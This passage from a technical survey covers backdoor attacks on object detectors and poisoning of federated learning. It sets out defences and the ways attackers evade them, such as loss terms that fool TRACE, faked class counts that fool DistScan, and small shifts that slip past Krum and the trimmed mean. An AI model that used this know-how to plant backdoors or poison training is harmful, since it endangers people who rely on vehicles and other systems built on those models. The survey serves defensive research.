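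A related trial on closed roads gave similarly mixed results. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) used real traffic cones to trigger a backdoor in a model that finds lane markings rather than objects. The attack worked in 57 per cent of 100 pictures taken by day and night, a lower rate than in simulation. Adding artificial rain, blur or obstructions reduced the rate to between 45 and 49 per cent.

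### From single frames to a moving vehicle

All these success rates are percentages of frames or of objects in frames, but a driving system combines many frames before it acts. A car travelling at 80 km/h takes 2.25 seconds to go from 60 metres to 10 metres from a sign, and a camera running at 30 frames per second captures about 67 frames in that time. If a backdoor hid the sign in 62 per cent of frames, independently each time, the chance of the sign staying hidden for ten frames in a row would be 0.62¹⁰, or less than 1 per cent. A system that keeps detections from earlier frames would almost certainly register the sign.

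In real footage, however, the light and the angle change slowly, so a trigger that works in one frame will probably work in the next. An average of 62 per cent could mean that the detector misses every sign intermittently, or that it misses about six signs in ten for the whole approach and the others are never affected. The first would be a nuisance, but the second could cause a crash. To tell them apart, researchers would need to report the largest number of consecutive frames in which the detector missed the sign on each approach.

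The basketball trigger worked best a few metres from the camera and less than half the time at 5 metres, so a car driving towards it could have recorded nearby objects well before the backdoor took effect. A tracker's memory helps less against SPONGE, because it also stores false objects.

Other sensors would help against some of these attacks. If the camera misses a pedestrian, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) may still detect an obstacle. Neither can read the number on a speed-limit sign, although a stored map might supply it. But detectors that use other sensors can also be attacked. *Physical Backdoor* (2024) describes heat-based triggers for thermal-camera detectors, with success rates of up to 98.38 per cent, and Ma and colleagues cite a disappearance attack on a lidar detector. An attacker who controls the training of a model that combines several sensors could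 also try to poison all its inputs together.

The trials are therefore strong evidence that a real object can trigger a backdoor in a detector, but much weaker evidence that this would make a complete vehicle fail. No trial used a backdoored detector to control a moving car, and most tested one or two trigger objects.

The researchers also planted every backdoor themselves, and none of these studies reports one in a detector that was already in use. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because an operator whose car missed a pedestrian would probably blame an ordinary detection error unless someone had reason to suspect that a T-shirt had triggered a backdoor.

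## Can a backdoored detector be found or repaired?

Defenders can find many backdoored detectors and repair some of them, but most methods rely on an assumption about the attack, and Detector Collapse breaks several of these assumptions. For example, a method that searches for a patch that makes the detector label cars as people will find nothing if the patch instead stops the detector from detecting any objects.

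A defender can inspect a detector before deployment, check or clean each picture while the detector is in use, or change the detector's parameters to remove the backdoor. The choice depends largely on what the defender can access. Abbasi and colleagues distinguish white-box defenders, who can examine the model's parameters or training data, from black-box defenders, who can only send it pictures and see its outputs.

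| Defence | When it acts | What it does | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODSCAN, Django | Before deployment | Searches for a patch that makes the model fail | Model parameters and training data |
| Module inconsistency analysis (MIA) | Before deployment | Compares the two stages of a two-stage detector | Output of both stages |
| DistScan | Before deployment | Counts the classes of boxes before NMS | Those boxes, some clean pictures and the training data's class counts |
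| Detector Cleanse | In use | Blends clean material into detected objects | Black-box access, clean material and knowledge of the attack |
| TRACE | In use | Changes the background and adds objects | Black-box access and public pictures |
| ODPure | In use | Damages and restores each picture | Black-box access and an image-restoration model |
| Fine-tuning, pruning | Repair | Changes or removes parts of the network | Model parameters and some clean pictures |

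### Searching for the trigger

ODSCAN assumes that the attacker wants a trigger that makes the detector label objects of one class (the victim) as another (the target). It searches for a patch that has this effect. If a small patch works on many images, the model probably has a backdoor.

A detector with 80 classes has 80 × 79 = 6,320 ordered pairs of victim and target classes, so ODSCAN first narrows down the candidates. It then optimises a patch for each remaining pair and uses the results to classify the model as clean or backdoored. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, explains that ODSCAN restricts the patch to a polygon. Without such a limit, the search can produce a pattern spread over the whole picture, which could not be placed on a real object.

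On 594 models from the programme's competitions, 290 of them backdoored, ODSCAN averaged 94 per cent accuracy and took a few hundred seconds per model. The methods it was compared with reached 61 per cent, which is not much better than the 51 per cent from calling every model clean.

Django, an earlier method, also reconstructs triggers. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) point out that both methods assume a specific victim class. BadDet+ and the attack by Luo and colleagues have no specific victim class, because their triggers are trained to work on objects of any class.

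### Comparing the two stages

MIA works only on two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN. If a backdoor affects mainly one stage, the two stages' predictions for a region should differ more than they do in a clean model. MIA measures this difference for each proposed region, averages it and flags the model if the average is above a threshold.

The method also includes a repair step. *BadDet+* describes this step as using only clean data, but Dunnett and colleagues' later paper describes it as needing backdoored data too. If the later description is right, most buyers could not use the repair, because they have no images containing the trigger.

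### Counting boxes by class

DistScan, which Wang and colleagues introduced in August 2026, checks a detector for a backdoor without looking for the trigger. A detector learns how common each class was in its training data, and this influences the thousands of weak candidate boxes it produces before NMS. Wang and colleagues found that training a backdoor into a detector shifts the mix of classes among these boxes, even in pictures without the trigger.

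To test a detector, the defender runs it on clean images, discards boxes with confidence below 0.0005, and counts the rest by class. The defender then compares each class's share of these boxes with its share in the training data.

Suppose 60 per cent of the labelled objects in the training data were cars, 30 per cent pedestrians and 10 per cent bicycles. The candidate boxes from two detectors have the following mix.

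| | Cars | Pedestrians | Bicycles | Divergence from training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |
| Clean detector | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.0004 |
| Backdoored detector | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.033 |

The last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With P for the detector's shares, R for the training shares and M for the average of the two, it is

½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ R log₂(R/M)

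where each sum runs over the classes. For the backdoored detector, M is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The first sum is 0.4 × log₂(0.8) + 0.5 × log₂(1.25) = 0.0322, because bicycles contribute nothing. The second is 0.6 × log₂(1.2) + 0.3 × log₂(0.75) = 0.0333. Half of each gives 0.033, about ninety times the clean detector's score. The divergence is 0 for identical shares and 1 for shares with no class in common, so 0.033 is still small in absolute terms, and the method depends on clean models having even lower scores.

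DistScan compares each class's share of the candidate boxes, so it can't detect a change in the total number alone. If a backdoor produced ten times as many candidates in every class, the divergence would stay the same. However, SPONGE and BLINDING shifted the shares of many classes unevenly, which changes the divergence.

### The test on 288 models

Wang and colleagues tested DistScan on their SPONGE and BLINDING models, along with 72 models trained with Chan and colleagues' global misclassification attack and 72 clean ones. Each comparison used 18 backdoored models and 18 clean ones. The table shows the percentage of models that each method classified correctly, first for PASCAL VOC and then for COCO, where random guessing would get 50% on either dataset.

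| Attack | DistScan, YOLOv5 | DistScan, Faster R-CNN | MIA, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPONGE | 100 / 100 | 97.2 / 91.7 | 50.0 / 50.0 |
| BLINDING | 100 / 97.2 | 100 / 94.4 | 88.9 / 77.8 |
| Global misclassification | 100 / 91.7 | 91.7 / 100 | 86.1 / 58.3 |

DistScan's average accuracy was 96.99 per cent. ODSCAN classified every model as clean, so its accuracy was 50 per cent throughout.

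ODSCAN had no suitable pair of classes to search for, because BLINDING and global misclassification affect every class and SPONGE produces false objects without a particular target class. Wang and colleagues add that ODSCAN looks for patches of a single colour, but a trigger may have a pattern, such as a chessboard. Raising the number of search steps from 30 to 100 did not help.

MIA's failure on SPONGE is stranger, with an AUROC of 0.00 on both datasets. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than random guessing. An AUROC of 0.00 means every SPONGE model got a lower suspicion score than every clean model.

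Wang and colleagues explain that Detector Collapse corrupts both stages together, which removes the disagreement that MIA measures. The two stages must have agreed more under SPONGE than in any clean model, because the AUROC would be near 0.5 if the backdoored models only looked like clean ones. Reversing MIA's rule would have caught every SPONGE model, but it would have done worse than guessing on BLINDING, where MIA's AUROC was 0.79 on VOC and 0.60 on COCO. Flagging unusually high and unusually low scores might catch both attacks, though Wang and colleagues don't report trying it.

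### How far to trust DistScan's accuracy

The accuracy of 96.99 per cent is somewhat inflated because Wang and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on the models they were testing. They did this for the competing methods too, so the comparison is fair, but a buyer with one suspicious detector can't choose thresholds this way.

The thresholds also seem to differ by attack. All three comparisons used the same 18 clean YOLOv5 models trained on COCO, and these models' scores don't depend on the attack. Yet one of them counted as a false alarm in the BLINDING comparison and none did in the other two. A buyer doesn't know which attack to expect, so they would have to choose one threshold for all of them. Wang and colleagues also describe a way to set the threshold from clean models alone, which is closer to the buyer's situation.

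AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and DistScan's was between 0.91 and 1.00 in all twelve comparisons. Its scores therefore do separate backdoored detectors from clean ones, at least for the strong backdoors in this collection.

Accuracy on Faster R-CNN depends heavily on the test pictures and the confidence cut-off. Wang and colleagues used cropped pictures of single objects, ten per class, because the model's second stage learns from regions rather than whole pictures. When they used random whole pictures instead, accuracy on COCO fell from 95.4 to 68.5 per cent. Raising the confidence cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 had nearly the same effect, lowering accuracy to 67.6 per cent. Accuracy on YOLOv5 stayed above 90 per cent at every cut-off they tried.

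They then trained 360 more models on VOC, adding Chan and colleagues' other three attacks and two more detectors, YOLOv8 and DETR. DistScan's mean AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.73 for MIA and 0.58 for ODSCAN. DistScan may have scored lower than before because attacks on a single class or object disturb the overall mix of classes less than SPONGE does.

ODSCAN's score of 0.58 is harder to explain given its 94 per cent accuracy on the TrojAI models. Some of the added attacks turn one class into another or hide a single class, which is closer to the attacks ODSCAN is designed to detect. The type of trigger may affect detection as much as the type of attack.

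### Checking each picture

A defender who can't examine the model can look for triggers in the pictures instead. Chan and colleagues proposed Detector Cleanse, a defence that does this, along with their BadDet attacks. It blends material from clean pictures into each detected object and measures how uncertain the prediction is. An ordinary object should become harder to classify, while a strong trigger keeps producing the same prediction. However, the defender has to know details of the attack to judge the result.

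*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TRACE, which doesn't need this knowledge. TRACE combines two tests, one for triggers that create objects and one for triggers that hide them.

To test for false objects, TRACE blends faint backgrounds, such as a fire or an underwater scene, into the picture. A detector's confidence in a real car changes with the surroundings, because it has learned that cars usually appear on roads, but its confidence in a false object created by a trigger hardly changes. Real stop signs are an exception, since their uniform shape and colour keep the detector's confidence nearly as stable. TRACE therefore compares objects with unusually stable confidence to reference pictures of their class and ignores those that match.

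A hidden object has no confidence score to track, so TRACE pastes small stop signs into the picture at random positions. In a clean picture, the detector finds the signs almost anywhere. It misses signs near a disappearance trigger, but when a sign covers the trigger, it finds the hidden objects again. TRACE treats a picture as suspicious when these changes are large.

On COCO, TRACE averaged an AUROC of 0.90 for YOLOv5, 0.85 for Faster R-CNN and 0.82 for DETR over seven attacks. Detector Cleanse scored between 0.63 and 0.66. Four defences designed for image classification did little better than chance, which supports Abbasi and colleagues' warning that such methods don't automatically work on detectors.

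TRACE was especially good at spotting Detector Collapse, with an AUROC of 0.97 for YOLOv5 and 0.94 for Faster R-CNN, probably because covering one patch can bring back a whole scene of missing objects. Zhang and colleagues tested only BLINDING, the version that makes objects disappear, and not SPONGE.

False alarms could be a problem in practice. A camera recording 30 frames per second produces 108,000 pictures an hour, so a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would flag 1,080 of them. The system would also need a safe way to handle rejected pictures, since discarding one would briefly leave a car without camera input.

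Speed is another limit. With the recommended settings, TRACE runs the detector about 80 times per picture, 30 times with new backgrounds and 50 times with pasted signs. For a YOLOv5 that takes 6.3 ms per picture, the check takes about half a second. If SPONGE slowed each run to 137.5 ms, as it did on an RTX 3090, the check could take 11 seconds, so the defence would multiply the delay the attacker wanted. Dunnett and colleagues consider such a check too computationally demanding to run on every input.

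### Cleaning the picture

*ODPure* tries to remove the effect of the trigger rather than reject suspicious pictures. It makes 45 damaged copies of each picture, using 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths. A generative image model then restores each copy. The damage is meant to destroy the trigger's pattern in many of the copies, and the restoration model is unlikely to recreate it. Real objects usually survive both steps.

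The detector runs on all 45 restored copies, and ODPure pools the resulting boxes. It groups boxes of the same class that lie close together and, by default, discards groups with fewer than about ten boxes. It keeps the box with the highest confidence from each remaining group.

ODPure's most striking result was on a YOLO detector trained on COCO, where the trigger changed the class of every object. The trigger lowered mAP to 0.4 per cent, and ODPure raised it to 52.0, close to the 52.8 on clean pictures. The table shows the attack success rates on COCO before and after cleaning.

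| Attack | YOLO | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 94.6 → 1.5% | 91.9 → 16.3% |
| Disappearance | 99.9 → 25.4% | 81.7 → 28.0% |
| Generation | 99.8 → 0.0% | 95.4 → 0.0% |

Disappearance is the hardest attack to undo because the vote keeps only objects that are detected in enough copies. This can remove false objects, but a hidden object must reappear in enough copies to be counted. After cleaning, about a quarter of the attacked objects were still missing, even though mAP was back to normal, because mAP barely reflects the loss of one class.

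ODPure takes about 15 seconds per picture on an RTX 3090, so one second of video at 30 frames per second would take seven and a half minutes. That is too slow for driving, but it could still clean a dataset or help investigators after an accident. Restoring the copies takes nearly all of that time. A single blurred and restored copy reduced the disappearance attack's success rate on COCO to 30.0 per cent, not much worse than using all 45 copies, and would presumably take about a third of a second. However, the researchers knew which kind of blur worked best on that trigger, which a defender wouldn't know.

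The tests of ODPure didn't include SPONGE or BLINDING. The misclassification attack came closest to a scene-level attack because it changed the class of all objects, but its trigger was 29 pixels wide, the same size as the triggers Chan and colleagues put on individual objects. Against BLINDING, ODPure would have to disable the trigger in enough copies for the vote to keep the real objects. SPONGE's false boxes could be harder to remove if they kept appearing in the same places across copies.

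JPEG compression takes little compute, but in tests of *BadDet+*, no level of it substantially reduced the attack success rate without seriously damaging ordinary detection.

### Fine-tuning and pruning

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, or training the detector a little longer on clean data. Zhang and colleagues tried this on YOLOv5 models backdoored with their Detector Collapse attack, using a tenth of COCO's clean test pictures. The mAP on pictures containing the trigger patch stayed under 13 per cent, compared with 32.6 per cent for a detector without the backdoor.

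Further training on clean images is a weak remedy because they don't contain the trigger patch. The detector already does well on these images, so the training tends to make little change to the parameters that respond to the patch.

Pruning removes parts of the network that are hardly used on ordinary pictures, in the hope that the backdoor is stored there. Zhang and colleagues ranked neurons by their average activity on clean pictures and removed the least active first. Removing more neurons did not restore mAP on pictures with the trigger, which suggests that the backdoor shares neurons with normal detection. This is plausible because the attack has to change predictions across the whole scene.

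BadDet+ also mostly survived fine-tuning. The tests used 50 or 100 clean pictures of traffic signs, about 2 and 4 per cent of the training data, and repeated each repair ten times with different pictures. The disappearance attack still hid more than 40 per cent of the signs in most cases. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a variant of fine-tuning that looks for more stable solutions, did not reliably remove it either. For misclassification, the older BadDet attack generally survived better than BadDet+.

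### Training against a substitute trigger

Dunnett and colleagues got better results by altering the clean pictures. Their method, adversarial fine-tuning, picks an object in a clean picture and computes a small alteration inside its box that makes the detector fail. It then trains the detector to recognise the object despite the alteration. The alteration can stand in for the unknown trigger because it probably exploits some of the same weaknesses.

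The defender doesn't know whether the real trigger hides objects or changes their class, so the defender aims the alteration at both effects and gives more weight to whichever is closer to succeeding. Suppose the detection threshold is 0.5, and a car has a car score of 0.55 and a pedestrian score of 0.10. Hiding the car means lowering its car score by 0.05, while producing a false pedestrian detection means raising the pedestrian score by 0.40. The formula puts about 55 per cent of the weight on disappearance and 45 per cent on misclassification. With this threshold, neither weight can exceed 62 per cent, so the defender never aims for one effect alone.

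The training step adds two penalties to the ordinary detection loss. One pushes the score of the object's true class above the threshold, and the other pushes the highest false score below it. Both apply only to the candidate boxes matched to the altered object, because the thousands of background boxes in the same picture would otherwise outweigh the correction.

Dunnett and colleagues tested the repair on FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO, with backdoors from BadDet and BadDet+. They used about 5 per cent of the training data (500 images from VOC and 100 of traffic signs). The table gives median results.

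| Repair | VOC, attack success | VOC, true class reported | Signs, attack success | Signs, true class reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best older method | 94.5% | 15.6% | 65.3% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 16.3% | 67.6% | 3.7% | 86.1% |

With only 1.25 per cent of the training data, the median attack success rates rose to 26.9 and 10.8 per cent, still far below those of the older methods. Accuracy on clean pictures was lower than with the older repairs, by at most a tenth of the detector's original mAP.

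The repair is weaker against disappearance attacks, which the medians don't show. After the repair, the trigger still hid 37.9 per cent of objects on VOC and 25.1 per cent of traffic signs, compared with success rates of 12.6 and 1.4 per cent for misclassification. On traffic signs, the two extra penalties raised the success rate of disappearance attacks from 13.8 to 25.1 per cent. A defender who knew the type of attack could choose better settings, but defenders usually don't know it.

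The repair doesn't cover triggers that create false objects on empty background, and Dunnett and colleagues didn't test it on SPONGE or BLINDING. It may not carry over to them easily, because it makes alterations only inside the boxes of real objects, while a Detector Collapse patch can sit on empty road and affect everything in view.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who controls the training can try to make the detector evade a particular defence. Zhang and colleagues simulated this for TRACE by adding a term to the training loss that gives triggered and clean pictures similar TRACE scores. The table shows TRACE's AUROC, followed by the attack success rate, as the term's weight increases.

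| Weight | Generation | Disappearance | Misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.94, 97.5% | 0.85, 89.3% | 0.93, 94.7% |
| 0.00005 | 0.88, 94.4% | 0.79, 84.1% | 0.89, 93.3% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75, 84.3% | 0.58, 75.2% | 0.70, 81.0% |
| 0.0005 | 0.62, 73.3% | 0.59, 58.3% | 0.61, 68.1% |

TRACE is described as resistant to such attacks because evading it makes the backdoor less effective, but the loss is surprisingly small. With a weight of 0.0001, the disappearance attack still worked three times out of four, and TRACE detected it barely better than chance. An attacker who needs a car to fail to detect just one pedestrian might accept that success rate.

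*ODPure* tests its method against triggers chosen to survive the cleaning. In the misclassification attack on YOLO with the COCO dataset, a sticker of a Poké Ball, which the restoration model might mistake for a real object, still had a success rate of 31.1 per cent after cleaning. In the same attack, the success rate of a plain white patch fell only from 95.0 to 62.3 per cent, because the patch has no fine pattern for the cleaning to destroy. The paper reports that ODPure lowers the success rate of such patches by over 60 per cent, but none of the twelve results in its table shows so large a fall. An attacker could choose this trigger without knowing about ODPure, since Luo and colleagues were already using a white patch in 2022.

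Unlike these tests, the main experiments on DistScan and adversarial fine-tuning used backdoors that were not designed to evade them. DistScan looks easy to target in principle, because an attacker could add a penalty that keeps the class shares on clean pictures close to those in the training data. It is not known whether SPONGE would still work under that penalty.

A dishonest seller could also evade DistScan without any extra training. DistScan needs the class counts of the training data, which a buyer may have to get from the seller. The seller could run the backdoored detector on clean pictures, note which classes it predicts most often and supply counts to match. Counting the labels in a public dataset avoids this only if the seller trained the detector on that dataset.

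## How does a federated server filter out malicious updates?

A federated server receives new updates every round and can examine each one before it affects the shared model, whereas a buyer can inspect only the finished detector. The server can't check the data behind an update, so most defences compare the updates with one another and limit the influence of any that look unusual.

### One extreme update among five

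Suppose five clients with equal weight send updates for a model with one parameter. Four are honest and send 0.6, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.7, which average 1.1. The fifth is malicious and sends −20. The plain average is now −3.12, so the model moves the wrong way, and sending −200 would make it −39.12. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that changing the clients' weights doesn't help, as long as every client has some weight.

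The median is the middle value, 1.0. The trimmed mean removes a set number of values from each end and averages the rest. With one removed from each end, it is (0.6 + 1.0 + 1.1)/3 = 0.9. Neither result changes if the attacker sends −200 instead of −20. Both are a little below the honest average, because the trimmed mean discards the honest 1.7 along with the −20, and the median shifts down by half a place in the sorted list.

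An update has one number for each parameter, and the server computes the median or trimmed mean of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean works only if the server removes at least as many values from each end as there are malicious clients, so unlike the median, it requires an upper limit on their number. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, tested both rules on 40 machines that jointly trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Two of the machines used false labels, with 0 changed to 9, 1 to 8 and so on. With plain averaging, this lowered accuracy from 88.0 to 76.8 per cent. Under the same attack, accuracy was 87.2 per cent with the median and 86.9 per cent with the trimmed mean.

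### Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan

Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its neighbours. Two malicious clients can defeat a simpler rule that keeps the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One sends a huge update that drags the average far away, and the other sends that average, which then has the smallest total.

Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates. With n clients, of which up to f are malicious, it scores each update by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. In the example, n is 5 and f is 1, so each score uses the two nearest neighbours. The update 1.0 has the lowest score, 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17, while −20 scores about 865. Krum therefore returns 1.0 and discards the other four updates.

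Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. If it keeps four here, it returns the honest clients' average, 1.1. It discards fewer of the clients' updates than Krum, and practitioners generally prefer it.

The proof for Krum assumes that honest updates are independent samples from the same distribution and vary little relative to the length of the true gradient. With 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, the gradient must be about 20 times as long as an honest update's typical distance from it. Gradients shrink as a model approaches its best parameters, so this condition becomes harder to meet late in training.

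A filter that compares whole updates by distance can also miss a large change to one parameter. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and honest updates typically differ from their average by 0.01 in each. An honest update is then about √1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10 away from the average. A malicious update that differs from the average by 10 in one parameter and matches it in all the others is no further away than an honest one.

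*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) pointed out that Krum can accept an update with a large malicious change to a single parameter, and proposed Bulyan to prevent this. With n clients and up to f attackers, Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly, setting aside the chosen update each time, until it has n − 2f candidates. For each parameter, it then averages the n − 4f candidate values closest to their median, which excludes the single large change. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 clients, so withstanding one attacker takes at least seven.

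### Limiting an update's length

Some rules scale down suspicious updates instead of rejecting them. *SoK*, a benchmark of federated attacks and defences by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes two such rules.

Norm bounding sets a maximum length for every update and scales down any that exceed it. With a limit of 2, the −20 becomes −2 and the average of the five updates is 0.48, which has the right sign but is well below the other four updates' average of 1.1. The rule doesn't check direction, so a malicious client can send an update of ordinary length that points the wrong way.

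Centred clipping limits how far each update can be from the previous round's result. If that result was 1.0 and the limit is 0.5, the −20 counts as 0.5 and the honest 1.7 counts as 1.5. The new result is 0.94, much closer to the honest average. The method depends on the previous result being sound, because an attacker who shifts it slightly also shifts the centre for the next round. It is also designed for clients that send momentum, a running average of their recent updates, which varies less from round to round.

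### Comparing directions

Adaptive federated averaging (AFA) computes a weighted average of the updates and measures the cosine similarity between each update and that average. The similarity is 1 if the two point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. AFA then discards updates whose similarity falls outside a range based on the mean, median and standard deviation of all the similarities.

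In the five-client example, the average is −3.12, so the malicious update has a similarity of 1 to it and the honest ones have −1. Keeping the most similar updates would therefore keep the malicious one. AFA can still reject it because AFA bases its accepted range on the similarity scores most clients share, and the malicious update's score is different.

*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) introduced divide-and-conquer (DnC), in which the server looks for a pattern across many parameters. The server takes a random sample of the parameters, subtracts the average update and finds the direction in which the updates vary most. It then removes the updates that lie furthest along that direction. It bases the number to remove on an estimate of the number of attackers.

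If honest updates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 10,000 sampled parameters, malicious clients can all shift every parameter by 1 without any single value looking strange. Along the direction of the shift, though, their updates are √10,000 = 100 away from the honest average, while honest updates vary by only about 1. Real parameters don't vary independently, so the contrast is smaller in practice.

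The table gives the assumptions behind each rule. Most of the limits come from conditions in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' benchmark, but the limit for AFA comes from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's general assumption of an honest majority.

| Rule | Most malicious clients among 50 | Needs an estimate of their number? | What honest updates should have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 24 | No | Similar values for each parameter |
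| Trimmed mean | 24 | Yes | Similar values for each parameter |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | 23 | Yes | Short distances between whole updates |
| Bulyan | 11 | Yes | Short distances and similar values |
| Norm bounding | 24 | No | Lengths below the limit |
| Centred clipping | 24 | No | Little change from the previous result |
| AFA | 24 | No | Similar directions |
| DnC | 24 | Yes | No direction with unusually large variation |

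These limits don't mean that 20 attackers are harmless. With norm bounding in particular, each additional malicious client can do more damage.

### A lie that looks honest

Honest clients send different updates, so every filtering rule has to tolerate some variation, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance. Suppose seven honest clients send −0.9, −0.3, 0.0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. Their average is 0.2 and their standard deviation is about 0.6. Three malicious clients all send −0.5, which is well inside the honest range.

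A trimmed mean that removes three values from each end discards −0.9 and two of the malicious values at the bottom, and 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 at the top. It keeps −0.5, −0.3, 0.0 and 0.3, which average −0.125. One malicious update passes the filter, and the model moves in the wrong direction. The table compares this attack with a crude one.

| Rule | Three clients send −20 | Three clients send −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
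| Plain average | −5.86 | −0.01 |
| Median | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Trimmed mean | −0.225 | −0.125 |
| Krum | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping seven | 0.2 | −0.14 |

The crude attack damages the trimmed mean slightly more than the subtle attack does, but Krum and Multi-Krum reject it. The subtle attack gets past all three defences. Krum selects a malicious update because the three malicious values are identical, which makes them one another's nearest neighbours. Plain averaging comes closest to the honest result under the subtle attack, since it dilutes the small change with seven honest updates.

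The attackers' small shift reverses the model's direction only because the honest average is small compared with the spread of the honest values. If every honest value were 5 higher and the attackers shifted theirs by the same amount, the model would still move in the right direction, but a little less far.

Small biases also add up when malicious clients all shift their updates in the same direction, whereas honest clients' deviations mostly cancel if they are independent. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and every update is the same distance from the true average. The honest deviations would together move the combined average by about 9 per cent of that distance, and the malicious ones would move it by 20 per cent.

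No rule can remove this bias completely. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure a rule's worst case by the squared distance between its result and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates. They show that for every rule this ratio is at least

f/(n − 2f)

With 10 attackers among 50 clients, the ratio is one third, which allows an error of about 0.58 standard deviations. When Multi-Krum keeps 40 updates, its worst-case error is between 1.15 and about 2.1 standard deviations. The same paper contains the first proof that Multi-Krum's error has an upper limit. People had preferred Multi-Krum to Krum for nine years without that guarantee.

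### What the early attacks needed to know

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) turned this weakness into a general attack. The attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation of the honest values for each parameter and shifts every malicious value by a limited number of standard deviations.

Baruch and colleagues give an example with 24 malicious clients out of 50. The attackers need two honest clients with even more extreme values to make up a majority of 26, which puts the malicious value at the median. Baruch and colleagues calculate that a shift of up to 1.75 standard deviations should work, but their formula treats all 50 clients as honest. With only 26 honest clients, about one should lie beyond that point, fewer than the two needed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues' benchmark uses a version of the formula that counts only the honest clients and gives about 1.4. The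 difference hardly affects Baruch and colleagues' experiments, which used shifts of at most 1.5.

In one experiment, a fifth of 51 clients shifted every parameter by one standard deviation while training a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy without the attack was 59.6 per cent. The attack impact was 66 per cent with Krum, 52 per cent with Bulyan, 45 per cent with the trimmed mean and 28 per cent with plain averaging, which has no defence. Plain averaging did best because it diluted the shift, as in the ten-client example, but it would still fail completely against a single extreme update.

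As originally described, this attack needs only the data of the clients the attacker controls, provided that they are numerous and typical enough to estimate the mean and spread of the honest updates. The attacker doesn't need to know the aggregation rule. But Shejwalkar and Houmansadr later wrote that the attack assumes complete knowledge of the honest updates, and Zhang and colleagues repeated this in their paper on flexible poisoning.

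Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, treated poisoning as an optimisation problem tailored to particular aggregation rules. Against Krum, for example, the attacker pushes each parameter in the opposite direction to its expected change, and searches for the largest push at which Krum will still select the malicious update. The attacker must know the rule or guess it correctly, and also needs the honest updates or an estimate of them from the clients it controls.

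Inner-product manipulation, also from 2020, can work even against a rule that guarantees a result close to the honest average. If that average is small, a nearby result can point the opposite way. In the ten-client example, the honest average is 0.2, and an update of −0.1 is half a standard deviation away but moves the model backwards. The attacker sends a negative multiple of the honest average, so it has to know that average but not the rule.

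An attacker can also use Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks without knowing the rule. The attacker picks a harmful direction, such as the opposite of the average honest update, and moves the malicious update as far in that direction as a distance limit allows. With Min-Max, the malicious update may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. With Min-Sum, the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates may be no larger than the largest such sum for any honest update. In the ten-client example, either limit would let the attackers go down to −0.9, the lowest honest value.

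An attacker who can see the honest updates can calculate these limits exactly. One who can't must estimate them from honest training on its own clients, but can do nearly as much damage without knowing the server's rule as with it. On CIFAR-10, without access to honest clients' updates, Fang and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy by 11.8 percentage points and the 2019 attack by 30.0. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attacks lowered it by 45.6 points when the attacker knew the rule and by 44.5 when the attacker didn't.

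All these attacks use genuine clients that the attacker has taken over. MPAF instead adds fake clients, which need access only to the global model, not to training data or honest updates. Zhang and colleagues consider MPAF and inner-product manipulation able to break only a few simple defences. Fake clients still undermine the assumption that most clients are honest, because an attacker who can register accounts freely can add as many as it needs.

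Most early attacks also treat each round separately, so the effects of one round may partly cancel those of another. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) argue in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that this makes the attacks less effective.

### When honest clients have different data

Most of these rules assume that clients' data come from the same distribution, but federated data often differ from client to client. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, call these differences a major obstacle to detection.

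When clients train on different data, their honest updates vary more, which gives attackers more room. If the spread of honest updates doubles, so does the shift that Baruch and colleagues' attack can hide, as does the maximum distance that the Min-Max attack allows between a malicious update and any honest one. The server can't simply tighten its filter, because it would then reject more honest clients.

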